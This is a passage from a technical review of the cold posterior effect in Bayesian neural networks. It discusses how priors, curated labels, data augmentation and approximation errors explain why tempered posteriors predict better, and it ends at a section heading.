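Marek and colleagues could use smaller values of $\alpha$ by starting from a network that already classified every training image correctly and by taking smaller steps. They attribute the failure from random starts to the sampler rather than the posterior. However, one of their plots shows that, on a plane through three SGD-trained networks, the DirClip posterior had its highest density at a network with a training accuracy of only 10 per cent. High density at one point does not mean that the region around it has high probability, but the good results may depend on where the sampler started.

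The predicted probabilities are also extreme. With a floor of $-50$, NLL on test images got worse as accuracy improved. Individual sampled networks gave the true class a log-probability below $-10$ on almost 10 per cent of test images, which networks from the cold posterior never did. Averaging fixes this if at least one network gives the true class a reasonable probability, but it took about 200 networks to reach an NLL similar to that of 20 networks from the cold posterior.

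Marek and colleagues also constructed a "confidence prior", which depends only on the largest class probability:

$$p(\hat{y}) \propto \left(\max_k \hat{y}_k\right)^{1/T - 1}.$$

If the top class is the true class $y$, multiplying the confidence prior by the ordinary likelihood $\hat{y}_y$ gives $\hat{y}_y^{1/T}$, which is the tempered likelihood. The two differ when the prediction is wrong. At $T = 0.1$, a network that assigns probability 0.9 to a wrong class and 0.1 to the true class scores $0.9^9 \times 0.1 \approx 0.039$, more than the $0.6^{10} \approx 0.006$ for a network that assigns 0.6 to the true class. The tempered likelihood would give the wrong prediction only $0.1^{10}$. The confidence prior therefore creates many local peaks at wrong answers, and existing samplers get stuck on them. The prior's value is theoretical, since its product with the ordinary likelihood approaches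 the tempered likelihood as $T$ goes to zero.

These constructions show that good accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not require tempering. They are weaker evidence that the Gaussian prior was at fault, because a prior can also compensate for a problem elsewhere, and these experiments used the augmentation that many suspect of distorting the likelihood. A prior with one term per training image is also unusual because each new image changes it and its influence does not fade as the dataset grows, so it behaves much like a second likelihood. Marek and colleagues still recommend cold posteriors in practice because they are far easier to sample.

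### Priors on functions

Tran and colleagues kept the prior independent of the labels and the size of the dataset, and tried to choose sensible functions in advance. Their target was a Gaussian process, whose behaviour is easier to specify than that of a network. Its kernel sets how similar the outputs for two inputs $x$ and $x'$ should be:

$$\kappa(x, x') = A^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x - x'\|^2}{l^2}\right).$$

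The amplitude $A$ controls the size of the outputs, and the length scale $l$ controls how far apart two inputs must be before their outputs can differ much. The method then adjusts the parameters $\psi$ of the prior on the weights until random networks resemble random draws from the Gaussian process:

1. Pick a small set of training images.
2. Draw functions from the Gaussian process and from networks with the current prior, and record their outputs $f$ on those images.
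3. Train a small extra network $\varphi$, whose slope may not exceed 1, to give the Gaussian process outputs higher values than the network outputs.
4. Change $\psi$ to reduce the difference that $\varphi$ found.

Steps 3 and 4 together solve

$$\min_\psi \max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{GP}}\left[\varphi(f)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{network}}\left[\varphi(f)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the simplest version, $\psi$ contains only two variances per layer, one for the weights and one for the biases. A more flexible version makes these variances random and tunes their distribution. After the adjustment, random LeNet-5 networks no longer assigned all digits to one class.

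For CIFAR-10, the team averaged 200 sampled networks and used no augmentation. The "matched" priors in the table are the ones tuned to the Gaussian process. The deep ensemble had five members.

| Method | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-20 NLL | VGG16 accuracy | VGG16 NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian, $T = 1$ | 85.34% | 0.498 | 81.47% | 0.581 |
| Fixed Gaussian, tuned temperature | 87.70% | 0.396 | 82.25% | 0.540 |
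| Matched Gaussian | 86.86% | 0.429 | 83.34% | 0.518 |
| Random variances, fixed | 87.26% | 0.409 | 86.03% | 0.435 |
| Random variances, matched | 88.20% | 0.381 | 87.03% | 0.413 |
| Deep ensemble | 87.77% | 0.393 | 81.96% | 0.776 |

This is some of the best evidence from convolutional networks for the view that the prior is at fault. Tempering gained 2.4 points for the ResNet without data augmentation, so augmentation can't explain that gain, and a different prior gained 2.9 points without tempering. However, much of the gain from changing the prior came from letting each layer's variance adapt to the data, which is simpler than using a Gaussian process. This accounts for 1.9 of the ResNet's 2.9 points and 4.6 of VGG16's 5.6. It also qualifies Wenzel and colleagues' finding that no single variance works, since the layers may need different ones.

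Tran and colleagues used tempering only with the fixed Gaussian prior in this comparison, so the matched priors might also do better at a lower temperature. The accuracies are well below the 92 per cent that an ordinary ResNet-20 reaches with augmentation. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that no theory shows a Gaussian process to be the right target.

### Priors taken from trained networks

A simpler way to rule out useless functions is to centre the prior on a network that already works. Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019), in *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, trained an ordinary network, took its weights $w_{\text{MLE}}$, and used

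$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(w_{\text{MLE}},\, 1), \qquad q_{\text{start}}(w) = \mathcal{N}\left(w_{\text{MLE}},\, (\delta\,|w_{\text{MLE}}|)^2\right)$$

as the prior and the starting distribution for mean-field variational inference. The constant $\delta$ makes the initial spread a set fraction of each weight. They kept the KL term at full strength.

| Network on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary training | Usual variational start | Start and prior from trained weights |
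|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 91.1% | 87.8% | 91.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |

On a video task with a 101-layer network, the usual method reached only 2.9 per cent accuracy and the new one 86.7 per cent.

The experiments changed the prior and the starting point together, and the starting point probably had most of the effect. For a weight of 0.1 and a prior variance of 1, moving the prior's centre from zero to the weight reduces the KL term by $0.1^2/2 = 0.005$. Over the roughly 273,000 weights of this ResNet-20, that adds up to about 1,400, which is small beside the 115,000 difference in training-set log-likelihood between perfect predictions and guessing. IVON's results also suggest that variational training needs to start from a narrow distribution around good weights.

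Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Train Your Loss*, transferred much more than a centre. They began with a ResNet-50 that had learned from ImageNet images without labels, continued training it briefly, and recorded how the weights moved. The average $\bar{w}$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of these movements define a prior for a new task:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(\bar{w},\, \lambda\Sigma), \qquad \lambda \ge 1.$$

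Here $\lambda$ is a scaling factor, unrelated to the KL weight. The covariance shows which directions in weight space leave the earlier task's loss nearly unchanged. The new classification layer has an ordinary Gaussian prior with mean zero.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and datasets of flowers and pets, sampling with the learned prior generally predicted best. SGD with the same prior came next, followed by standard fine-tuning, which uses the pretrained weights only as a starting point. Sampling with a mean-zero prior was less accurate than all of these, though on CIFAR-10 it had a better NLL than standard fine-tuning. The learned prior helped most with training sets of intermediate size. Replacing $\Sigma$ with equal variances in all directions reduced accuracy, so the shape of the prior matters as well as its centre.

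SGD with the learned prior already beats standard fine-tuning with about the same amount of computation, so much of the benefit does not require a Bayesian average. Sampling takes about five times as much training, and prediction takes ten times as much computation. The main comparisons varied the prior and the training method but not the temperature, so they do not show whether a learned prior removes the cold posterior effect.

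Later work has continued in this direction, including Kim's 2026 method, which centres the prior on pretrained weights. In *Priors Matter*, van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025) found a cold posterior effect without data augmentation in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards instead of labelled images. They then trained networks on other tasks and fitted a flexible distribution to the weights of each layer. This distribution worked better as a prior for a new task than a Gaussian or a Laplace.

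### Is a learned prior still a prior?

The argument for $T = 1$ assumes that the true weights were drawn from the prior and that the prior was chosen without using the training labels. A prior fitted to those labels breaks this assumption. In the earlier coin example, using the posterior after one head as a new prior and counting the same head again raises the expected probability of heads from 2/3 to 3/4, which is exactly the result of tempering the likelihood at $T = 1/2$. An overconfident prior of this kind would therefore have the same effect as tempering.

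Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they take their prior from the training data, but they use the data only to set the prior's centre and keep the variance at 1, so they reuse little of the information. Fortuin and colleagues also looked at networks trained on their benchmark datasets, but took only the general shape of the weight distribution from them.

Learning a prior from other data is legitimate in principle. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues call it "entirely principled" provided that the labels used for the new task played no part, and point out that any informative prior comes from earlier experience. If the same weights had produced both datasets, Bayes' rule would require using the first posterior as the second prior:

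$$p(w \mid D_1, D_2) \propto p(D_2 \mid w)\,p(w \mid D_1).$$

Good weights for ImageNet differ from good weights for a set of pet photographs, so in theory the prior should describe how good weights vary from task to task. Van der Vaart and colleagues at least sample that variation by using several tasks. A single pretraining run measures only how precisely one task determines its own weights, so Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had to widen the prior by multiplying its covariance by $\lambda$, which they chose by accuracy on held-out images from the new task. For a Gaussian, this is the same as raising the density to the power $1/\lambda$. The learned prior is therefore itself a tempered posterior, with a temperature above 1 on the pretraining data.

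## The view that the likelihood misdescribes curated labels and augmented images

The standard likelihood treats each training label as one person's judgement of one fixed photograph, which is a poor description of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The people who compiled these datasets left out photographs that were hard to label, so the remaining labels are unusually reliable. Training code also crops and flips the photographs at random, and every altered copy keeps the original's label. Either practice could make $T = 1$ give the labels too little weight, in which case a temperature below 1 would correct a mistake in the likelihood.

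### Labels that several people agreed on

When Alex Krizhevsky compiled CIFAR-10, he paid students by the hour to label the images. He told them that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and he checked every label himself. The compilers of ImageNet accepted an image only if several online workers agreed on its label. In Aitchison's simple model of this practice, someone draws an image $x$ at random and shows it to $S$ people. Each person independently picks class $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x, w)$, where $w$ are the weights of the true network. The image enters the dataset only if all $S$ people pick the same class.

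The probability that all of them pick $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x, w)^S.$$

An image that made it into the dataset has likelihood $p(y \mid x, w)^S$. The logarithm is $S \log p(y \mid x, w)$, so the image counts $S$ times, as it would under a tempered likelihood at $T = 1/S$.

Take an ambiguous image with two possible classes, where each person picks the more likely class with probability 0.8. With $S = 5$, all five pick that class with probability $0.8^5 = 0.32768$, and all five pick the other with probability $0.2^5 = 0.00032$. In the remaining 67 per cent of cases they disagree and the image goes in the bin. If they do agree, their label is the more likely class with probability

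$$\frac{0.32768}{0.32768 + 0.00032} = 0.999.$$

A single labeller would pick the less likely class for one in five such images. Among the images on which five labellers agree, they would all pick the less likely class for only about one in a thousand. The single-labeller likelihood therefore allows for far more unlikely labels than the dataset contains.

Aitchison explains that the likelihood must include the probability that the labellers agree, because an image's presence in the dataset carries information about the weights even before anyone looks at the label. If a network gives each of two classes 50 per cent, five people agree only 6 per cent of the time. If it gives them 95 and 5 per cent, they agree 77 per cent of the time. Finding the image in the dataset therefore makes the confident network about twelve times more plausible relative to the undecided one. Multiplying the probability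 of agreement by the probability of the label given agreement gives $p(y \mid x, w)^S$. The second factor alone, which is the 0.999 above, is $p(y \mid x, w)^S$ divided by its sum over all classes, or the ordinary softmax with every logit multiplied by $S$. Using it as the likelihood would be wrong, which fits the earlier finding that rescaling the logits inside the likelihood does not remove the cold posterior effect.

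The model also explains why tempered probabilities do not sum to 1 over the classes, which Wenzel and colleagues had raised as an objection. In the example they sum to 0.328, and the remaining 0.672 is the probability that the five people disagree.

The correspondence with tempering is still only approximate. A complete likelihood would include a factor for every discarded image, equal to the average probability of disagreement over the whole pool of images. This factor is larger for networks that are unsure about many images, so it works against the tempering. Computing it for CIFAR-10 would require knowing what the original pool looked like. The test images also went through the same selection, but the usual test score uses the probabilities for a single labeller. For both reasons, Aitchison expects the best temperature to be only roughly $1/S$.

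In simulations with a known Gaussian process, curating the training data alone did not produce a cold posterior effect. With the complete likelihood, including the discarded points, the best KL weight was 1. Aitchison then trained on only the agreed points with the single-labeller likelihood, as in ordinary practice. The best weight stayed near 1 when the test set included the discarded points and used the correct probabilities. It fell roughly in line with $1/S$ only when testing also followed ordinary practice.

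### Tests with relabelled and noisy data

The most direct test on real images used Galaxy Zoo 2, a collection of galaxy photographs, each classified by about 50 volunteers. Nobody had selected these galaxies for agreement among the volunteers. Aitchison compared a random set of 12,500 images with a curated set of the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, keeping the mix of classes the same. Each set had 2,500 training images and 10,000 test images. As the temperature fell, the test error and the negative log-likelihood (NLL) both changed by a factor of about three on the curated set, but by only about 20 per cent on the random set. Training used randomly rotated copies in both cases, so augmentation alone cannot explain the difference. However, the curated galaxies were also easier to classify, and the test images were curated along with the training images.

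If the effect comes from hidden agreement between labellers, it should disappear once the training data include every labeller's answer. CIFAR-10H comes close to this, with about 50 new labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For almost half of the images, all the labellers agreed. Aitchison trained a ResNet-18 on these 10,000 images and tested it on the 50,000 images normally used for training. Low temperatures helped a great deal when the network was trained on the single original label for each image, but the benefit almost vanished when it was trained on all the new labels.

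Using fifty labels per image also makes the likelihood about fifty times stronger, whatever the labels are. In *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, Noci, Roth and colleagues separated this strengthening from the content of the labels. They moved a tenth of each original label's weight to the other classes and multiplied the log-likelihood by 50. This also removed the cold posterior effect, without any new human judgements. They then tried sampling fewer labels per image from CIFAR-10H. The effect appeared only with five or fewer labels, and with ten or more the best temperature was at least 1.

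The result with ten labels is hard to interpret because Noci and colleagues used augmentation and found from the code that Aitchison had too. Each original label may reflect agreement among about ten people, or the augmented copies of an image may together need to count about ten times as much as one image. Osawa and colleagues had already chosen that factor for CIFAR-10 for other reasons. Experiments on CIFAR-10H cannot distinguish between these explanations if they use augmentation.

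Adding errors to the labels has the opposite effect. When Aitchison replaced a growing share of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, the advantage of low temperatures shrank and eventually reversed. Aitchison concluded that a bad prior over network weights was an unlikely cause, since label noise should hardly affect it. That conclusion seems too strong, because each label should count for less when some are wrong, which should raise the best temperature regardless of what had made it low.

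Noci and colleagues also built a curated dataset in which they controlled the number of labellers. They used SVHN, about 73,000 photographs of house numbers from Google Street View. They trained a small network on part of the data, flattened its overconfident probabilities, and drew $S$ labels from it for each remaining image. Only images with unanimous labels stayed in. Curating the training set alone produced no cold posterior effect, however large $S$ was. Curating the test set as well did produce one. This matches the Gaussian process simulation, and suggests that low temperatures help here because a test without ambiguous images rewards confident predictions. (The paper's list of settings marks augmentation as on for these runs, although the text presents curation as a separate cause, so the isolation may not be complete.)

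The curation model has the most trouble explaining a result on unmodified datasets. SVHN and CIFAR-10 are both curated, in their test sets as well as their training sets. Yet when Noci and colleagues sampled from the posterior on the full datasets without augmentation, $T = 1$ was close to the best temperature on both. Real curation may be less strict than unanimous agreement, which would weaken its effect, but then curation cannot be the main reason why a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 needs a low temperature.

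Aitchison also found a very strong cold posterior effect without any sampling, so sampling errors cannot explain it. The experiment used SGD to search for a single posterior peak in a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, and giving the likelihood more weight greatly improved the result. A prior that is too strong could explain the effect, because multiplying the log-likelihood by $1/T$ has the same effect on the peak as multiplying the weight decay by $T$.

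### A setting for how noisy the labels are

The argument from curation is a special case of a broader one that Kapoor and colleagues make. A modeller should be able to state how often the labels are likely to be wrong or arbitrary. In regression, the noise variance $\sigma^2$ of a Gaussian likelihood does this:

$$\left[\exp\left(-\frac{(y - f)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\right]^{1/T} = \exp\left(-\frac{(y - f)^2}{2\,T\sigma^2}\right).$$

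For a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance $\sigma^2$, tempering the likelihood at temperature $T$ gives the exact posterior of the same model with noise variance $T\sigma^2$, as *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments* (2026) notes. Lowering $\sigma^2$ for more precise measurements is uncontroversial. The standard softmax likelihood has no corresponding noise parameter, so a modeller who knows that a tenth of the labels are wrong would use the same formula as one who knows that they are all correct.

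To see what the formula assumes, suppose that all sets of class probabilities for a training image are equally likely before anyone sees its label. This is a Dirichlet distribution with one imaginary count for each of $C$ classes. Observing the label adds one real count, so the expected probability of the observed class becomes

$$\frac{2}{C + 1}.$$

The expected probability of a training image's observed label is 18 per cent with ten classes and 2 per cent with a hundred. A tempered likelihood counts each label $1/T$ times instead of once. With a hundred classes and $T = 0.01$, the expected probability rises to $101/200$, or 50.5 per cent. Real networks will not match these figures, because a prior on weights does not make all class probabilities equally likely and because images share the same weights, but the calculation shows how little one label can change a prediction on its own.

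The noisy Dirichlet model, which Milios and colleagues introduced in 2018 for Gaussian processes, leaves the label at one count and shrinks the imaginary counts from 1 to a small number $\alpha$:

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(w) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left[\prod_{k=1}^{C} p(k \mid x_i, w)^{\alpha - 1}\right] p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

The expected probability of the observed class is now $(1 + \alpha)/(1 + C\alpha)$, which is again 50.5 per cent with a hundred classes and $\alpha = 0.01$. Here $\alpha$ has the same role as the noise variance, so a modeller sets it low for clean labels and high for unreliable ones. The last factor is the ordinary softmax likelihood at $T = 1$. The bracket is the prior that Marek and colleagues later had to clip, which favours confident predictions regardless of the label.

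Kapoor and colleagues used the Gaussian approximation to this model, which converts labels into regression targets as Rossi and colleagues' starting scheme does. For $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, the target for the correct class is about $-0.35$ with a variance of 0.69, and the target for every other class is about $-20.7$ with a variance of 13.8. A network that matches these targets is practically certain of the correct class.

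They tested the model on CIFAR-10 with augmentation, using a ResNet-18 and SG-MCMC. With the softmax likelihood, accuracy was highest at $T = 0.001$ and clearly lower at $T = 1$. With the noisy Dirichlet model at $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature and close to the best at $T = 1$. They also corrupted different shares of the labels in CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At every level of corruption, tuning either the temperature or $\alpha$ gave better accuracy than the standard likelihood, and the best value changed with the share of corrupted labels. On TinyImageNet with many wrong labels, the noisy Dirichlet model was much more accurate than tempering.

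These experiments show that a network can do well on augmented images at $T = 1$ if its model favours confident predictions in some other way, but $\alpha$ must then be tuned instead of $T$. The value that worked, $\alpha = 10^{-6}$, is hard to accept as an honest belief about labels. With ten classes, it implies that the expected probability of the observed class is only about 0.000009 below 1, yet the CIFAR-10H labellers disagreed at least once on more than half of the images. Such an extreme $\alpha$ probably also compensates for something else, and augmentation is the obvious candidate.

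### How much evidence an augmented image carries

Suppose training uses $K$ altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$ of an image with label $y$. There are three simple ways to turn the network's predictions for the copies into one term of the log-likelihood:

$$\text{adding: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y \mid x'_k, w)$$

$$\text{averaging log-probabilities: } \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(y \mid x'_k, w)$$

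$$\text{averaging probabilities: } \log\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(y \mid x'_k, w)\right]$$

This example uses $K = 10$ and compares a network that gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on every copy with one that gives it 0.4. In the last column below, a network instead gives the correct label 0.9 on nine copies but 0.01 on the tenth, perhaps because the crop has cut off most of the animal.

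| Rule | How strongly the image favours the better network | Worth in ordinary images | Log-likelihood with one bad crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding | 1,024 to 1 | 10 | −5.55 |
| Averaging log-probabilities | 2 to 1 | 1 | −0.56 |
| Averaging probabilities | 2 to 1 | 1 | −0.21 |

Ordinary training code averages log-probabilities over the augmented copies of an image, usually without anyone having chosen this. It makes one random copy of each image in the batch at each step, and over many steps the gradients average out to the gradient of the middle formula. Kapoor and colleagues showed that SG-MCMC then targets a posterior on the enlarged dataset of $Kn$ images, with the likelihood of each copy raised to the power $1/K$. Relative to the enlarged dataset, this posterior is warm, with a temperature of $K$. Cooling it to $T = 1/K$ cancels the power on the likelihood, so the copies' log-probabilities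 are added instead of averaged.

The label still counts once in total, but the network now has $K$ images to learn from one label's worth of evidence. If the copies look very different to the network, each one has only a tenth of a label's worth of evidence when $K = 10$. Kapoor and colleagues built an extreme case with Gaussian process regression, in which they shifted the copies so far that predictions for a copy were unrelated to predictions for the original. With four and then ten copies, the fit to the original points became steadily vaguer, just as it would at $T = 4$ and $T = 10$. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, augmentation also worsened the fit to the original training images over a wide range of temperatures.

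Adding makes the opposite mistake. If all ten alterations left the image unchanged, adding would count one fact ten times. Even with real crops, the ten labels are not independent, because one person labelled one photograph and the code copied that label. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, argue that an image can be rotated by any angle, so the number of possible copies is infinite, and adding them all up would leave the prior with no influence.

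Bachmann, Noci and Hofmann (2022), in *How Tempering Fixes Data Augmentation in Bayesian Neural Networks*, worked out the right weight for a simple problem. The task is to estimate the mean of some numbers whose natural variance is $\sigma^2$. Each number has $K$ copies, and each copy contains fresh noise of variance $v$. Copies of the same number are correlated because they share the original. If a modeller ignores this and adds up all the copies as if they were independent, a tempered likelihood recovers the correct posterior exactly at

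$$T^* = \frac{v + K\sigma^2}{v + \sigma^2}.$$

Dividing $K$ by $T^*$ gives the number of independent copies that would carry the same evidence. For $K = 10$:

| Noise variance in the copies | $T^*$ | Independent copies with the same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 10 | 1 |
| Equal to the natural variance | 5.5 | 1.8 |
| Nine times the natural variance | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| Without limit | 1 | 10 |

Ten noisy copies of a number therefore give between one and ten times as much information about the mean as one noisy copy, but never more than the original number does. Image augmentation can add information because the person who chose the alterations knows that a cat shifted by four pixels is still a cat.

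For regression with a network, Bachmann and colleagues found that the errors on two copies of an input have a correlation of

$$\frac{\sigma_\epsilon^2}{\sigma_\epsilon^2 + v_f},$$

where $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the noise in the labels and $v_f$ is the variance that the alterations cause in the true function's output. If the true function ignores the alterations completely, the correlation is 1 and all the copies together are worth one image. In between, tempering reduces the error from ignoring the correlation but cannot remove it completely.

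The paper describes its best temperatures as hot, but they are cold on the usual scale because the paper counts the data differently. Bachmann and colleagues count all $Kn$ copies and expect a best temperature between 1 and $K$, while ordinary code counts $n$ images, which divides every temperature by $K$. With 150 copies of each image, a best temperature of 15 on their scale is 0.1 on the usual one.

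### Experiments with augmentation on and off

After rerunning Wenzel and colleagues' code, Izmailov and colleagues ran it without data augmentation. They also tried filter response normalisation (FRN) in place of batch normalisation, because batch normalisation, like augmentation, makes the likelihood hard to interpret. All the runs used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10.

| Normalisation | Augmentation | Accuracy at $T = 1$ | Accuracy at $T = 0.1$ | NLL at $T = 1$ | NLL at $T = 0.1$ |
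|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | On | 87.46% | 91.12% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| FRN | On | 85.47% | 89.63% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Batch | Off | 86.93% | 85.20% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| FRN | Off | 84.27% | 80.84% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Cooling the posterior helps when the training images are augmented and hurts when they are not, whichever normalisation the network uses. Wenzel and colleagues had already published a similar result in an appendix, where they turned augmentation off and replaced batch normalisation. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that the cold posterior effect is largely an artefact of augmentation.

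With batch normalisation, augmentation raises accuracy by 5.9 points at $T = 0.1$ but by only 0.5 points at $T = 1$, the standard posterior. Augmentation usually helps much more than this, and we would expect such a small gain if the altered copies received too little weight.

If image augmentation is the reason lower temperatures help, more varied augmentation should require lower temperatures. Kapoor and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, comparing temperatures by negative log-likelihood (NLL) on test images.

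| Augmentation | Approximate number of copies | Best temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal or vertical flips | 2 | 1 |
| Crops, with or without flips | 100 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| AugMix, which combines many kinds of alteration | Very large | 0.0001 or lower |

The order is as predicted. For crops, the best temperatures give each photograph the weight of 10 to 100 images, within the range from one to $K$. For AugMix, they give it the weight of at least 10,000 images. One labelled photograph probably doesn't carry that much evidence, so low temperatures may also help with AugMix for some other reason.

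The effect should also depend on the network. If a network gives nearly the same output for every copy of an image, the copies add little and $T = 1$ should be about right. Bachmann and colleagues tested this with group convolutions, layers designed to make a network less sensitive to flips and 90-degree rotations. Adding 90-degree rotations to the augmentation considerably lowered the best temperature for an ordinary ResNet-20, but hardly changed it for the version with group convolutions. When they made the network even less sensitive by removing strides (steps that skip positions in the image), and used only flips and 90-degree rotations, the standard posterior predicted almost as well as the best tempered one. Adding a random rotation of 10 degrees, which the layers were not designed for, moved the best temperature away from $T = 1$ again.

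This is probably the best evidence that the weight of the copies matters. The best temperature moved when the researchers changed how different the copies looked to the network, even though the images and labels stayed the same. But changing the layers also altered the prior over functions, so the experiment does not completely separate the effect of the likelihood from that of the prior.

Nabarro and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They began by objecting that averaged log-probabilities do not form a valid likelihood. Suppose a network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on one augmented copy of an image, and 0.5 and 0.5 on another. Averaging the log-probabilities and converting back gives 0.67 and 0.22, which add up to 0.89 instead of 1. If the invalid likelihood caused the cold posterior effect, a valid one should remove it.

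They built two valid versions, one that averages the probabilities over the copies and one that averages the logits and then applies the softmax. The results can differ a lot. If the logits are 10 and −10 on one copy and −1 and 1 on another, averaging the logits gives the first class a probability of more than 99.9 per cent, while averaging the probabilities gives it 56 per cent. When the probabilities are averaged, a network can be confident about an image only if it is confident about nearly all of its copies.

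The experiments used a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight altered copies per image and 300 sampled networks. Some runs drew new copies at every step, so the method could only estimate a lower bound on the likelihood. Others used the same eight alterations throughout, which made the likelihood exact. Each kind of run averaged either logits or probabilities over the copies, giving four combinations. The samplers' kinetic temperatures matched their targets. Low temperatures still improved predictions in three of the combinations, including the exact version with averaged probabilities. Averaging logits over eight fixed alterations removed the effect but gave clearly worse predictions than the other combinations. The best result came from averaging probabilities over new copies at $T = 0.001$.

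This rules out the idea that the effect exists only because the likelihood is invalid, but the copies may still receive too little weight. Both valid versions give each image only one label's worth of evidence, as the table for $K = 10$ shows for averaged probabilities. Kapoor and colleagues similarly reply that a valid likelihood may still describe poorly how the data arose, since nobody labels a photograph by considering every possible crop. They derived their own likelihood, which accounts for the dependence between copies, but it was much harder to sample from and brought no significant benefit over simple tempering. Bachmann and colleagues object that Nabarro and colleagues treat the copies as hidden causes of the photograph, when the code makes the copies from the photograph.

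*On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) gives conditions under which augmentation strengthens the cold posterior effect for any training loss, even one that doesn't come from a valid likelihood. Roughly, this happens when augmentation makes the loss on the training images a better guide to the loss on new images. Lowering the temperature then helps because it gives the training loss more weight.

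### The effect without augmentation

If augmentation were the only cause, switching it off would always bring the best temperature back to 1. Noci and colleagues looked for exceptions by training on random subsets of the data, where the prior has more influence, using the same number of training steps for each. Curation should not depend on the size of the subset, so on Aitchison's account the best temperature should be the same for every subset size.

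| Data | Augmentation | Cold posterior effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full SVHN and CIFAR-10 | Off | None |
| Full SVHN and CIFAR-10 | On | Present |
| SVHN subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images | Off | Present, stronger for smaller subsets |
| MNIST and IMDB subsets | Off | Present when small |
| CIFAR-10 subsets | Off | Almost none |

They concluded that augmentation is sufficient but not necessary to produce the effect, and that the results on subsets suggest a bad prior. They found the same trend in a toy problem with points drawn from two overlapping Gaussian clusters, for which the best boundary is a straight line. They trained a network with one hidden layer, using the full dataset at each step, and the advantage of low temperatures grew as the number of points shrank. With 32 points, the boundary was also simpler at $T = 0.01$ than at $T = 1$, which suggests that the Gaussian prior gives too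 much weight to complicated functions.

The exception in the last row weakens the case for applying this to the main dispute, which began with a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Kapoor and colleagues add that very small datasets cause a separate problem for Bayesian neural networks, because the data leave some directions in weight space almost unconstrained. Still, Tran and colleagues found a result similar to the SVHN one when tempering improved a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation. This conflicts with the runs by Izmailov and colleagues and may reflect differences in the prior or the sampler.

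More recently, Cheng and colleagues switched off augmentation on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 and varied the temperature from 1 down to $10^{-7}$. Two mean-field methods, Bayes by Backprop and IVON, had a pronounced cold posterior effect, while methods that train a group of networks and push them to differ from one another had only a weak one. All the methods used the same images and labels, so a fault in the likelihood alone cannot explain why the effect was so much stronger for the mean-field methods.

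### What the disagreement turns on

Hardly anyone disputes the SG-MCMC measurements on CIFAR-10, where the cold posterior effect is strong with augmentation and mostly absent without it. The dispute is partly about which model should be the reference. Izmailov and colleagues treat the model without augmentation as the proper Bayesian one, and it works at $T = 1$. Nabarro and colleagues consider that model wrong because it ignores the fact that crops and flips preserve an image's label, so they regard its good behaviour at $T = 1$ as the artefact. The accuracies favour the reference chosen by Nabarro and colleagues, since the cooled network with augmentation beats the standard posterior without it by more than four points. But better predictions do not show that the augmented model's likelihood is right, and in theory $T = 1$ is guaranteed to be best only if it is.

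The other open question is how much evidence the augmented copies of one photograph provide. If they provide as much as many separate images, ordinary code gives them too little weight and a low temperature corrects the likelihood. If they provide little more than a single image, the low temperature must be compensating for the prior or for sampling errors. The experiments described above provide only indirect estimates, based on the temperature that gives the best predictions, which also depends on the prior and the sampler.

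Collecting a separate label for each augmented copy of a photograph would settle much of this. Nabarro and colleagues note that the labels would be independent if a different person looked at each copy, so summing their log-probabilities would give the correct log-likelihood without correcting for correlation. Researchers could train the same network on the same ten copies of each photograph, once with ten fresh labels and once with one shared label, and find the best temperature for each case. Both the training and test photographs should come from an unfiltered pool, so that curation doesn't affect the comparison. A trained network could replace the human labellers, as in the SVHN experiment by Noci and colleagues, which would make the study affordable and give researchers the true label probabilities.

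If the likelihood is the main problem, $T = 1$ should work best with fresh labels. With a shared label and the same sum of log-probabilities, the best temperature should lie between 1 and 10, and its value would measure how much information the copies add. If low temperatures still work best with fresh labels, the problem must be in the prior or the sampling. Repeating the comparison on a network small enough for HMC would then distinguish between the two.

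## The view that the approximation is at fault

The prior and likelihood may be good enough, and the exact posterior at $T = 1$ might predict well, but nobody can compute it for a large network. Practical methods use a simpler approximation instead. If the approximation's predictions are too uncertain, a low temperature can remove the excess uncertainty. The best-developed version of this argument concerns the mean-field approximation, which treats the weights as independent of each other.

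Mean-field approximations can overestimate the variance of a network's predictions even when they underestimate the variance of each weight, as Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. This explains how cooling can correct the approximation even though it shrinks the weight variance further. Mean-field approximations have a reputation for overconfidence because of their small weight variance.

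### A worked case with two weights

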